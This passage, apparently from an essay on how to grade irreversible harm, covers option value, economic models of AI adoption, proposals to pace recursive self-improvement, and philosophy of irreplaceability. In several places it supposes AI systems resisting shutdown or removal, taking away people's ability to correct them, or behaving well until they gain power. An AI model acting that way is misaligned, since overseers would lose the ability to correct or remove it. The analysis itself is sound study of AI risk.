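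Quasi-option value avoids the problem by weighting each option by how likely it is to turn out to be the best one available, and by how much better it would then be than the next best. Splitting one travel date into 24 departure times therefore adds almost nothing, and an option that nobody would ever take adds nothing. Having more options can even be a disadvantage, for example for someone who would gain from making a promise they could not break.

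Weighting the options brings back the value judgments that counting them was meant to avoid. The weights are especially hard to choose when the people who will use the options haven't been born, since their preferences may differ from ours. This gives some support to Henry's emphasis on variety. When we don't know what later generations will want, keeping options that differ from one another, such as old forest and farmland, is more likely to provide it than keeping many versions of the same option.

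### Losing the ability to correct

In every example so far, somebody learns the truth and can act on it. A city that logs its forest loses one option, but its council can still learn from the mistake and make other decisions. If people lose the ability to make choices and correct mistakes, they can't act on anything they learn afterwards.

Such a loss can be large even without direct damage. Suppose people will face ten more deployment decisions like the one above, each worth 10 units because withdrawal is free. An AI system then takes away their ability to delay or withdraw anything, but does no other harm. Each later decision is now worth at most 4 units, so people have lost at least 60. Counting only the harm that the system did directly would put the loss at zero.

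An analyst who could foresee the ten decisions could include the 60 units in the severity of the first, but nobody can list the decisions that people will face over the next century. The value of a particular forest depends on a fairly small set of possible uses, whereas the ability to correct mistakes is useful in situations no one has thought of yet. This is a good reason to protect that ability separately instead of waiting for an estimate of its value.

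The number of options is an especially poor guide here. People living under an AI system that had taken control might have more goods, entertainments and places to visit than anyone has today, yet have lost the ability to remove the system or change its aims. A temporary ban on a product, by contrast, takes away an option but leaves people able to lift the ban.

The reasoning also applies to an AI system's decision whether to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) analyzes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the person knows what is best and acts on it, the robot's gain from deferring has the same formula as quasi-option value. If the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, acting at once is worth 2 and deferring is worth 8, a gain of 6.

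The gain falls to zero if the robot is certain whether its action is good. A robot that is certain but wrong would see no benefit in being switched off, although everyone else would. The gain also depends on the person's judgment. If the person is right with probability a, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 14a − 6, which exceeds 2 only if a is above about 57%. Someone who trusts AI systems to make better decisions than people might therefore regard human control as a drawback. But that trust can be mistaken, and people who had kept the ability to correct the system could still do so when they found out.

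The ability to correct mistakes can also weaken by degrees. It requires people to notice something has gone wrong, agree on what to do, and have the means to do it against any resistance. A company that can't monitor its models has lost part of this ability even if its off-switch still works, and so has a government that can see the problem but depends on the system to run its power grid. These weaknesses are easier to check in advance than the value of options nobody has yet imagined. For example, an operator can hold a drill to see whether staff notice a planted fault.

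## Economic models of AI deployment that is hard to undo

In the two-period example, waiting was worth more than deploying because tests would show after one period whether the system was harmful, even if nobody was using it. Economists who model AI adoption disagree about whether information arrives this way. If it does, the difficulty of undoing a deployment is a good reason to delay. But if people can learn about the dangers only by using the system, a careful regulator may have to allow some deployment to discover them.

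### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have harmful uses across many sectors, which they call a "disaster". After a disaster, every sector that still uses the technology suffers damage each year in proportion to how capable the technology is.

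When a disaster strikes, the sectors that can return to the old technology do so at once and suffer no harm, while the others must keep using the new one permanently. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

At first nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a random time, so each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. In the paper's numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. It falls at the same speed whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption mostly for simplicity, though they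 add that people can often recognize misuses before a technology is in full use.

A sector should switch when

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

Here μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss from being stuck is all the later damage plus the old technology's forgone output, minus the new technology's output, with later years discounted.

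Suppose a disaster would cause damage each year worth three times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the discount rate is 4%, and η is 50%. Being stuck with the new technology would then cost about 193 years' worth of the sector's present output. At the start, the expected loss from having switched is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 193, or nearly a full year's output every year, while the gain is zero because the two technologies are equally productive. After 35 years without a disaster, the new technology is about 23% more productive and the expected loss has fallen to about the same amount, so the sector should switch then.

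If η is zero, the right-hand side is zero too, because η multiplies the severity of the disaster. Every sector should then switch as soon as the new technology is more productive, however severe the disaster would be. All the caution in this model therefore comes from irreversibility and none from risk aversion, since the planner cares only about expected values.

Acemoglu and Lensman plot adoption only for an η of 50%, with damages ranging across sectors from one to five times output. The same formula gives the dates below for other values of η, provided no disaster has occurred before then.

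| Chance of being stuck (η) | First and last sectors switch, if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | The same, at 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | years 6 and 22 | years 2 and 34 |
| 50% | years 18 and 43 | years 9 and 59 |
| 90% | years 24 and 52 | years 13 and 69 |

Raising η from 10% to 50% adds 21 years to the wait in the slower-growth case, but raising it to 90% adds only 9 more. The chance of a disaster keeps shrinking while people wait, so a fairly short extra wait offsets a large rise in η. Adoption also speeds up over time. In the slower-growth case with an η of 50%, only about 29% of sectors have switched by year 30, and the rest switch within the next 13 years.

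### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

In the table, faster improvement in the technology leads the first sectors to switch sooner but the last ones to switch much later. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the delay. Damage grows with the technology's capability, so a stuck sector loses more each year. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so waiting a few years matters less. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls to zero.

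This result holds only if damages exceed the technology's benefits. The paper's appendix shows that with milder damages, faster growth can be a reason to adopt sooner. The result also depends heavily on stuck sectors staying stuck forever. If people could free a stuck sector after 20 years on average, the damage from being stuck would fall from the equivalent of 500 years at the current rate to 19 in the faster-growth case, and from 71 to 16 in the slower one. With an η of 50%, the last sectors would then switch in about year 15 under faster growth and year 24 under slower growth, reversing the surprising result. Anyone using the model to argue that rapid AI progress calls for slower adoption therefore needs to show that the damage would last for many decades.

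The model is also one of the few that give irreversibility a monetary value. Companies adopt the technology too soon because they bear only part of the damage they cause. A tax on its use, charged before any disaster happens, could correct this. The right tax is proportional to η. For a sector where damage would be four times output and companies would bear half of it, the tax at the start would be about 71% of output if η is 50%, and about 14% if η is 10%. Because few regulators could estimate such figures for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a simpler rule, under which companies in low-damage sectors choose freely and those in high-damage sectors must wait until a set date.

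### Learning through use

Some harms may appear only when people use a technology widely. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, uses the term "lab learning" for the process that Acemoglu and Lensman assume, and contrasts it with learning by doing. In his model of learning by doing, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the level of adoption in that period. The planner therefore has a 50% chance of discovering the harm at an adoption level of 0.5, and can't discover it without some adoption.

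This changes the two-period example, with its gain of 10 units a period, loss of 30 units and 20% chance of harm. A company now learns nothing by waiting, so waiting is worth only 2 units.

| | Time reveals the harm | Only use reveals the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, withdrawal impossible | 4 | 4 |
| Deploy now, withdrawal free | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 8 | 2 |

Deploying immediately is now the better choice, even if nobody can ever withdraw the system. The chance to learn is no longer a reason to wait, because waiting does not produce the learning.

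When withdrawal is free, Gans finds that the planner should adopt either fully or not at all, and that full adoption can be right even when the first period is expected to do more harm than good. Suppose the chance of harm is 30%. The company expects to lose 2 units in the first period, but it learns whether the system is benign and keeps it only if it is. The second period is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 units, for an expected total of 5. In this example, full deployment is worthwhile at any chance of harm below 40%, but an analyst who ignored learning would deploy only below 25%.

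Irreversible adoption pulls in two directions. Wider use is more likely to reveal a harm, but leaves more use that nobody can reverse. If the company deploys at scale x in the first period, keeps that scale if it discovers a harm and otherwise expands fully, its expected value is

2 + 8x − 6x²

This is highest at a scale of two-thirds, where it is about 4.67, compared with 4 for full deployment and 2 for none. The best scale falls as the chance of harm rises. Below about 14%, the company should deploy everywhere at once. Between 14% and about 29%, it should deploy partially, and above 29%, not at all. When time alone revealed the harm, waiting also became better than deploying at about 14%. Above that point, irreversibility is still a reason for caution, but the cautious choice is now to deploy at a smaller scale instead of waiting.

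Gans's argument suits the harms the paper mainly discusses, such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. Earlier information technologies raised similar worries, and people could see many of the effects as they occurred. The argument is weaker for harms that use does not reveal quickly. If one period of full use had only an even chance of revealing a harm, the threshold below which full deployment with free withdrawal is worthwhile would fall from 40% to about 31%.

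It is weaker still if a system behaves well for as long as people could easily remove it. Gans assumes that every uneventful period lowers the estimated chance of harm. But a system that would cause trouble only after gaining more power would produce the same uneventful record as a safe one.

Policy partly determines which model applies. Gans points out that measures to limit harm after adoption make faster adoption more attractive, and that a government that chooses delay needs to make sure the required learning happens. In the example, a delay with no tests planned is worth 2, although the regulator may believe it is worth 8.

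### A speed limit that responds to evidence

Real technologies probably allow for both kinds of learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine them in *Technology Speed Limits*, which models a company deciding how far to develop or deploy a technology over time. The company can raise the scale or hold it steady but never reduce it. Both a larger scale and the passage of time may reveal whether the technology is good or bad, and the two can interact, as when a side effect of large-scale use becomes visible only years later.

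The company's interests don't exactly match society's. It may ignore some of the harm or capture an unusually large share of the gains, so it is more willing to take risks. It also knows at least as much as the regulator. The regulator can use what it knows to tax, penalize or cap the company's choices.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a ceiling on the technology's scale that depends at each date on the evidence so far. The company may choose any scale up to the ceiling without penalty but may not exceed it. The regulator finds the ceiling by working out what scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself.

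In the two-period example, suppose that if the system is harmful, time alone has an even chance of revealing it in the first period, and use adds a separate chance equal to the scale of deployment. A regulator in full control would deploy at one-third scale in the first period, then expand fully if nothing bad had emerged and stay at one-third otherwise. This plan is worth about 5.33, and its scales become the ceilings. If time alone revealed nothing, the first-period ceiling would be two-thirds, as in Gans's model. If time alone had at least a two-thirds chance of revealing the harm, that ceiling would be zero, and the company would have to wait.

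Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about such limits. They assume that the technology is either good or bad, that the regulator and the company initially agree on the probability that it is good, and that the company is at least as well informed as the regulator and no more risk-averse than society.

Under those assumptions, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in their first theorem that no other system of taxes, penalties or caps gives society a better guarantee than the speed limit. A policy's guarantee is how well society does under that policy if the company learns in the way that is worst for society. The result still holds if the regulator is also unsure how far the company's interests differ from society's.

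The company might know no more than the regulator, in which case no policy can do better than the regulator's own best plan. It is harder to prove that the speed limit never does worse than that plan. Suppose a company that would bear only a quarter of any harm stays below the one-third ceiling. It is less worried about harm than society is, so it must have learned something that makes expansion look bad, or expect to soon. Either way, its restraint also benefits society. For example, if it has discovered that the system is harmful and doesn't deploy it, society avoids losing 10 units in each period.

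The second theorem requires a finite number of possible scales. It shows that the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy among those that give the guarantee against both unknown learning and unknown interests. A policy is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator cannot switch to another policy that would do at least as well in every case and better in some. Time-consistency is useful because governments find it hard to bind their successors. A threatened penalty may not be believed if the regulator would later prefer to cancel it, whereas the regulator always has a reason to keep to this limit.

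"Worst case" has a narrower meaning here than in the maximin rule. The regulator guards against the worst case for what the company knows and wants, but still uses a probability that the technology is dangerous. The ceiling depends on that probability, so the theorems don't help a regulator who has no reliable figure for it.

The assumption about the company's interests also matters. If fear of lawsuits made a company more cautious than society, its slow progress might not benefit anyone else, and a speed limit can't make it go faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a single company, so they leave out the pressure from rivals that makes real limits hard to enforce. They do not say who should set the limit or how to monitor it.

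They argue in retrospect that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a lot. This is some evidence for learning through use. But a gamble with a 20% chance of disaster turns out well four times in five, so a good outcome is only weak evidence that the risk was worth taking.

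### What is learned, by whom, and before which step

The disagreement between these models is mostly about information, and much less about how bad irreversible harm is.

| Model | What is learned | By whom | Before which step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Whether a disaster is coming | Everyone at once | Each further sector's switch |
| Gans | Whether AI already in use is harmful | The planner | Expansion or withdrawal, but never the first use |
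| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Whether the technology is good or bad | The company, and to some extent the regulator | Each increase in scale |

A single AI system can belong in more than one row. Testers can find out before release whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, but learning how ten years with an AI tutor affects children takes both wide use and time. An argument for delaying or hurrying AI as a whole is therefore likely to be right about some harms and wrong about others.

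A proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, shows why the three questions matter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation and called for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help to build better ones. A company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

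Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the delay as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the delay could get longer. Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during those days, according to Parekh (*AI*, 2026).

Using a model for research is reversible in the sense that a company can stop at any moment, but the results may be irreversible. Once the model has found a better training method, people can't unlearn it, and they might be unable to control a successor built with that method. If the harm is of this kind, using the model for research is the right step to delay.

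### What a wait of 60 to 90 days could be worth

The two-period example gives a rough idea of how much people would have to learn during a wait to justify it. Let each period last a year, and suppose that nobody can undo the step once a company has taken it. A 60-day wait loses about 8% of the 4 units that going ahead would be worth. If nobody learns anything, the wait is only a loss. But if testers never reject a benign model, the wait is worthwhile provided they catch more than about 3% of harmful ones. For a 90-day wait, the threshold is about 5%.

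These requirements are low because a short wait gives up little. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a less careful rival takes the lead, which could make the losses from waiting much larger. Even so, it suggests that critics of the proposal need to argue either that the losses would be far larger than those from the delay alone or that testers would find almost nothing.

Whether testers would find anything depends on the other parts of Amodei's outline. Companies would have to assess a model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside the companies, so people who don't profit from going ahead would also know the risks. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's terms, this would give the regulator better information and so help it set a better ceiling.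 Without those measures, the wait would depend on what the company chose to investigate and disclose.

Waiting can also give people time to repair a problem. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a dangerous technology may become safe over time and repair is harder at larger scales. Repairing a harmful model is worth more than detecting it, since society gets the model's benefits as well as avoiding its harms. In the example, a 60-day wait would be worthwhile if it led to the repair of just over 2% of harmful models.

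The wait may slow AI progress less than its length suggests. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and estimated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

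Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reaches similar figures for the AI Futures Project. Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. They also rest on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

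Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a simpler calculation. If six more generations of models separate us from AI that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, which Häggström considers absurdly little. The calculation assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Gould and Bostock's figure is only 37 days because they drop that assumption.

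Amodei has suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed wait would not provide that much time. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. These are objections to using the waiting period to gain time for safety research in general. They are weaker objections to using it to test a particular model, because a 50-day test fits into a 60-day wait even if the wait barely delays superintelligence.

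The proposal also differs from an adaptive speed limit, because a waiting period controls how soon a new model can work on its successors but not how much more capable each successor is. If one generation brought a very large jump in capability, the company could comply fully and still make that jump on little evidence. The agency's power to lengthen the wait would help if the agency used it in response to test results. Another of Amodei's principles is closer to a ceiling on scale. As Parekh summarizes it, companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

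### Harms that leave nobody to learn

In all three models, the decision-maker survives the harm and chooses again. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner switches every sector it can back to the old technology, and Gans's planner reduces adoption if adoption is reversible. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator can at least prevent further growth. A harm that eliminates the decision-maker, or takes away its power to act, removes that later choice, so nobody can learn from such a harm by suffering it.

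This greatly weakens the case for learning through use. Being able to withdraw the system for free adds nothing if the damage in the first period leaves nobody able to stop it.

Starting with a smaller deployment may not reduce the risk either. Gans assumes that damage is proportional to the scale of adoption, so a trial at one-tenth scale does one-tenth of the damage. That is reasonable for misinformation or lost jobs. But if a system could copy itself and resist removal, one copy might do as much damage as a thousand, and a small trial would then be as risky as full deployment.

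Acemoglu and Lensman assume that whether one sector can switch back is independent of whether the others can. With an η of 50%, about half of the sectors that adopted the technology can therefore switch back, which leaves the economy a working part from which to recover. If an AI system took control, all the sectors would be stuck at once. Their planner would be indifferent between these two cases because the expected loss is the same, but people in the second case would have no way to correct anything.

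Acemoglu and Lensman also chose their 20% chance of disaster by doubling a survey's median estimate of about 10% for existential risk, to allow for lesser misuses. Half of the 20% therefore represents outcomes that their planner could not survive. They point to the economist Charles Jones, who does model a small chance that AI causes human extinction. In his model, the answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who are already rich, and nobody learns about the risk over time.

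Evidence about a harm of this kind has to come from something milder, such as a test, a near miss or the behavior of a weaker system. People then have to judge whether a more capable system would behave the same way. Years without incident are poor evidence of safety if the danger begins only above a level of capability that no system has reached. A regulator who relaxed the limits after each such year could become most confident just before the danger began.

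## Grading by the uniqueness of what is lost

A fourth account grades irreversibility by uniqueness, so that a loss is more irreversible the harder it is for anything else to replace what was lost. The economic models put every loss on a single scale, where a large enough gain in one good can make up for the loss of another, but some losses don't seem to work this way. If the last tigers died, few people would think that a payment, or the discovery of a new beetle, made up for it.

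When harms are graded by restoration cost or recovery time, a harm counts as over once the earlier state, or one as good, returns. If the lost good is unique, no substitute is as good in the way that matters, so only the return of the original would end the harm.

### Sunstein's second conception

Sunstein presents uniqueness as a second conception of irreversible harm, separate from option value. He thinks option value best suits climate change and uniqueness best suits the extinction of species. People who object to an extinction mean both that it is permanent and that they don't value a species the way they value money. The same is true of a beach, a friendship or a child, and someone who thought a friendship equivalent to a sum of money would misunderstand friendship.

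In *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law*, Sunstein (1994) calls goods incommensurable when people do not assess them along a single metric. He denies that such goods are infinitely valuable. People will pay only a certain amount to protect an endangered species, and parents take some precautions for their children but not others.

Sunstein also admits that the incommensurability conception does not imply any particular level of precaution. Option value supports an irreversibility premium, but incommensurability is only a reason for officials to keep in mind what kind of good is at stake when they put a figure on it, and does not help them choose the figure.

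A good can be incommensurable with money and still be easy to replace. Pleasure is worth having for its own sake, but Bradford (2024) points out in *Irreplaceable Value* that dessert tomorrow can make up for missing dessert today. Matthes (2013) observes in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability* that the owner of an irreplaceable painting may have good reason to sell it, and need not think that art and money are valuable in the same way. Incommensurability therefore doesn't explain why a substitute for a lost thing would fall short.

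### Why a substitute falls short

One explanation, which Sunstein takes from the political theorist Robert Goodin's *Green Political Theory* (1992), appeals to where a thing came from. People may value a wild river for its origins and history, which an artificial watercourse does not share, however closely it resembles the river. The blog post *Destroying one ecosystem and constructing another* applies the same thought to buildings, using a hypothetical policy that lets developers flatten Blenheim Palace, an English country house, for a shopping mall if they build a replica nearby. Most people would find that disturbing, even if the replica were just as beautiful.

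A thing can also be irreplaceable because of its connection to a particular person. Matthes discusses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in which Sharon values an ugly bracelet only because a friend gave it to her. A prettier bracelet from a shop would be no substitute, since it didn't come from the friend. Joseph Raz, whom Matthes also quotes, says more generally that a replacement may be as good as the original, or even better, without being good in the same way. Someone can therefore admit that the replacement is better and still have reason to regret losing the original.

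The philosopher G. A. Cohen goes further in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), arguing that valuable things have a claim to protection simply because they exist. He defends a bias towards keeping them, even when something more valuable could replace them. On his view, someone who destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the first as a mere container for beauty. There is some reason not to scrape down even a five-minute-old painting to reuse its pigment. Other reasons can outweigh this one, so it may be right to demolish a building to make way for a better one and still be distressed that the old one has gone.

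Nebel (2021) argues in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that Cohen's argument has a gap. Even if we should care about valuable things themselves, it doesn't follow that we should refuse to exchange them. Suppose you lose one of Princess Diana's dresses while acquiring another that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. It isn't obvious that you have more reason for regret than if the dresses were merely useful. Cohen's principle also seems to protect too much. Pleasant sensations are good in themselves, but nobody has a reason to prolong one indefinitely when a better one is available.

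*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) bases the reason for regretting a loss on people's attachments instead of on the thing lost. People grow attached to what makes up their lives, breaking those attachments is painful, and someone who always wants to replace what they have with something better is unlikely to be content. This explains the bracelet case well, and also why the wish to restore something fades after it has gone. But it is awkward for very long-lasting losses, because this reason for regret disappears once everyone who was attached to the thing has died, even though the thing hasn't come back.

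### When everything is irreplaceable

All these explanations face a version of the objection that every loss is irreversible. No two objects have exactly the same history, so everything is irreplaceable in some sense. Bradford's example is a penny with dings, scratches and dirt that no other penny shares. A rule that protects whatever is unique would therefore protect this penny too.

Matthes answers that an object is irreplaceable in a meaningful sense only if every plausible substitute would fail to be valuable in the same way. A stolen umbrella has its own history, but its owner wants to stay dry, and another umbrella works equally well. Bradford proposes a stricter test, on which an object has irreplaceable value if its value depends centrally on properties that nothing new can acquire. The Sistine Chapel's ceiling matters largely because Michelangelo painted it, and no one can make another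 ceiling with that origin. The penny's scratches are just as impossible to reproduce, but they add nothing to its value.

Both tests exclude the penny, but people still have to decide what makes a thing valuable. In an example from the philosopher Christopher Grau, a collector who wants any guitar that Jimi Hendrix played will happily exchange one for another, while a collector who wants the one from Woodstock will accept no substitute. Sunstein found the same difficulty with descriptions of acts. Matthes replies that people must justify the description they choose. Someone who keeps every object they have ever touched because each has its own history has made a mistake about value. That is probably right, but reasonable regulators could still disagree about whether a particular marsh is more like the Woodstock guitar or the penny.

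Something can be irreplaceable and still be minor. Bradford's list of irreplaceable things includes a nineteenth-century thimble and a button from a First World War uniform. Matthes imagines the last umbrella in a world where nobody can make another. The umbrella would be irreplaceable, even though its only use would be to keep off the rain. Uniqueness, like permanence, isn't enough by itself to justify special precautions.

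Uniqueness is harder to apply to people, because if each person is irreplaceable, every death is an irreplaceable loss. A rule against such losses would then cover any activity that sometimes kills people, including driving, surgery and house building. Under that rule, a fatal road accident would differ from human extinction only in the number of victims, which is already counted as part of severity.

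Bradford's test doesn't help for people, because it was built for art and historical objects. Philosophers usually think people matter because they have consciousness and rational autonomy, but each newborn child has or will develop these too. By that test, people would be replaceable, which is hard to believe. Bradford concludes that people must have a different kind of irreplaceable value that is equally weighty in everyone.

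### The last of its kind

A defender of uniqueness can reply that special caution should be reserved for losing the last member of a kind. Bradford argues that if only one of the roughly 650 surviving Stradivarius violins were left, people would have reason to go to much greater lengths to protect it than they now have for any of the 650, though the violin itself would be no better. It would have a greater degree of what Bradford calls irreplaceable value, which Bradford suggests is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of objects left.

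Taken literally, the formula gives each of 650 violins a degree of 1/650. Losing one barely changes the figure for the others, but losing one of the last two doubles it for the survivor, from 1/2 to 1. The degrees of the surviving violins add up to 1 until the last one is destroyed, when the total falls to zero. This captures the idea that the last loss is special. But degree can't be the only measure, because a fire that destroyed half the violins would leave the total unchanged.

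Counting the remaining members can also mislead, because it often matters whether new ones can arise. If every bowl in a certain style breaks but the potters are still alive and teaching, the craft survives and they can make more bowls. If the last potter dies without an apprentice, the craft ends, even if thousands of its bowls remain in museums. The reply is stronger if it covers the loss of whatever produces new members, such as teachers, breeding animals or a working legislature.

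Nebel offers some support for caring about the loss of a whole kind of thing. People don't mind when one pleasant sensation gives way to a better one. But if humans lost the capacity for sexual pleasure and gained a greater capacity for intellectual pleasure, many would regret the change, even if people felt better overall.

The reply still depends on how finely people divide things into kinds, since every violin is the last of its kind if the kind is narrow enough. Biology provides one way to limit this. Matthes considers a choice between saving one species with a long separate evolutionary history and saving several closely related species that have others like them. Saving the group preserves more species, but there is a case for saving the single species because it shares less of its history with any other. Maron, Ward and colleagues instead call ecological assets irreplaceable if people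 cannot plausibly restore or replace them in time to conserve the ecosystems and species concerned. This test is easier to apply, but it makes uniqueness depend partly on recovery time.

### What the reply leaves out about individual deaths

A concern for kinds hardly explains why the death of one person among eight billion matters, because humanity continues and new people can still be born. Yet having another child would not make up for grieving parents' loss, because the child who died mattered as a particular person.

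A person can be irreplaceable even if those who grieve for them later recover. Matthes discusses evidence from the philosopher Dan Moller that bereaved spouses are surprisingly resilient and tend to remarry quickly. But someone can have good reason to begin a new relationship without thinking that the new partner takes the old one's place.

Ranking all losses by uniqueness alone would lead to ugly conclusions. In 1944 the British writer Harold Nicolson wrote in *The Spectator* that he would save St Mark's in Venice even if it meant his sons' deaths, since "the irreplaceable is more important than the replaceable". Matthes finds it hard to say which is more distasteful, Nicolson's readiness to weigh his sons' lives against a building or the implication that human lives are replaceable. The last-of-its-kind reply doesn't commit anyone to Nicolson's view unless uniqueness is the only thing that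 counts.

Nebel himself proposes that we have reason to preserve some valuable beings because their survival is good for them. This explains more of what is wrong with an individual death, since the death is a loss to the person who dies, whatever happens to the species. It is a strong reason to prevent deaths, but it applies equally to common and rare kinds of death. It is best to count this reason in the severity of a harm, and to keep the last-of-its-kind reply for what is lost in addition to the individuals.

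### Does uniqueness add anything to severity?

Bradford's violin example suggests that the reasons to protect each violin grow stronger as the number falls, even though its value stays the same. An economist would probably answer that scarcity has made the last violin more valuable, so a proper estimate of severity already includes the change. American courts have required agencies to count what Sunstein calls "existence value", which is what people would pay to preserve a place or species they may never see. A regulator who has counted existence value in full shouldn't add a premium for the same concern.

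Such an estimate leaves out the bias in favor of existing things that Cohen argues for. The accident that destroyed a city's only copies of some recordings was a loss of 35 units. Suppose the city could instead have chosen to destroy the recordings and use the space for something worth 36. If the figures include everything people care about, the exchange is justified under conventional analysis, with a gain of 1. Under Cohen's bias, that gain is too small to justify it. If the bias required a margin of 20%, the replacement would have to be worth at least 42.

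A required margin is in effect an irreversibility premium, and it doesn't depend on duration or future learning. But the 20% figure is invented, and the philosophers don't supply one. Cohen, in a passage quoted in the blog post *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007), declined to say how much the bias should count in practice, explaining that philosophers care more about which ingredients go into a cake than about the proportions. Bradford does rule out an unlimited premium, since it would be absurd to live on thin gruel for the rest of one's life to save a mediocre painting, however irreplaceable, but leaves the size of the premium for later work.

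Whether to accept any margin depends on whether one judges choices only by how much good they produce. Someone who does will see no reason to turn down a gain of 1. Martin (1979), in *The Concept of the Irreplaceable*, argues that utilitarians can explain most appeals to irreplaceability, but not the case for preserving things that are irreplaceable because of their history. Utilitarians may conclude that this case is sentiment, while others will take it as evidence against utilitarianism.

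Uniqueness is more clearly useful for judging offers to make up for a loss. Madock (2021), in *The Irreplaceability of Place*, argues that when people in small island states lose their homeland, they lose an irreplaceable good, and that plans to compensate them for individual or territorial rights overlook this. New land may be well worth having, but no one should count it as repairing the loss.

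### What AI might end

AI could contribute to the end of a language or a craft without any accident or attack. If machines make good bowls cheaply, young people may stop training as potters, and if everyone uses AI systems in a few large languages, parents may stop passing on a small one. Each decision can be sensible for the person who makes it. But once the last speaker dies, even thousands of hours of recordings don't fully preserve the language.

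An AI system trained on those recordings might speak the language fluently. Whether it would be an adequate substitute depends on why the language mattered. For a linguist who studies its grammar, the system might be nearly as good as a living speaker. For descendants who wanted to talk as their grandparents did, it could be a useful teacher, but the line of speakers would have been broken. These losses are real but limited, and people can greatly reduce them for little money, for instance by funding a few apprentices while the last masters are still working.

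Human self-government is unusual in that it may be irreplaceable even though each example of it can be replaced. A new democracy can be as good as an old one, so a democracy's value doesn't depend on an unrepeatable history the way a Stradivarius's does. If one country loses self-government, others remain to show how it works, and its people may win it back. Permanent human disempowerment would end self-government everywhere and remove the conditions for starting it again.

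The obvious substitute for self-government would be rule by AI systems that made better decisions. Someone who values self-government only for its results would have to accept that substitute if the results were better, just as the owner of a stolen umbrella accepts a new one. But many people also value making their own collective decisions, including some bad ones, and no ruler can give them that by deciding well for them. On Matthes's test, self-government is then irreplaceable in the relevant respect. If attachment were the only reason for keeping it, as on Quigley's account, that reason would weaken as generations grew up who had never governed themselves.

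Human extinction would end every human language, craft and government at once and leave no one to start new ones. Evolutionary distinctness is a poor measure of this loss, since humans have close living relatives and a biologist might rank an isolated reptile lineage higher. Human activities such as arguing about justice and recording history have no known equal.

Extinction would be bad mostly because everyone alive would die and all the good lives that might have followed would never happen. Neither reason depends on humanity being unique. A hypothetical case isolates what uniqueness adds: AI systems replace humanity and go on to have lives as numerous as ours would have been, and slightly better. An analyst who only added up the value of lives might approve if the later gain outweighed the deaths, or if humanity died out painlessly through falling birth rates. Cohen's argument still gives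 a reason to object, because people would have exchanged something valuable that already existed for something slightly better.

One weakness of that reason is that what it protects changes over time. According to Quigley, Cohen accepted that a bias towards existing things favors a newly created thing over the restoration of an older one. Once the AI successors existed and had lives of value, the same principle would protect them against anyone who wanted to bring humanity back at their expense.

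## Irreversible losses caused by precaution

The four gradings have so far measured only the harm that a precaution is meant to prevent. But precautions can also cause irreversible losses, and a rule against irreversible harm then forbids both action and inaction by regulators. The delayed oil project in Alaska was a mild example, since the oil stays in the ground, and climate policy is a more serious one.

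### Sunk costs and lasting warming

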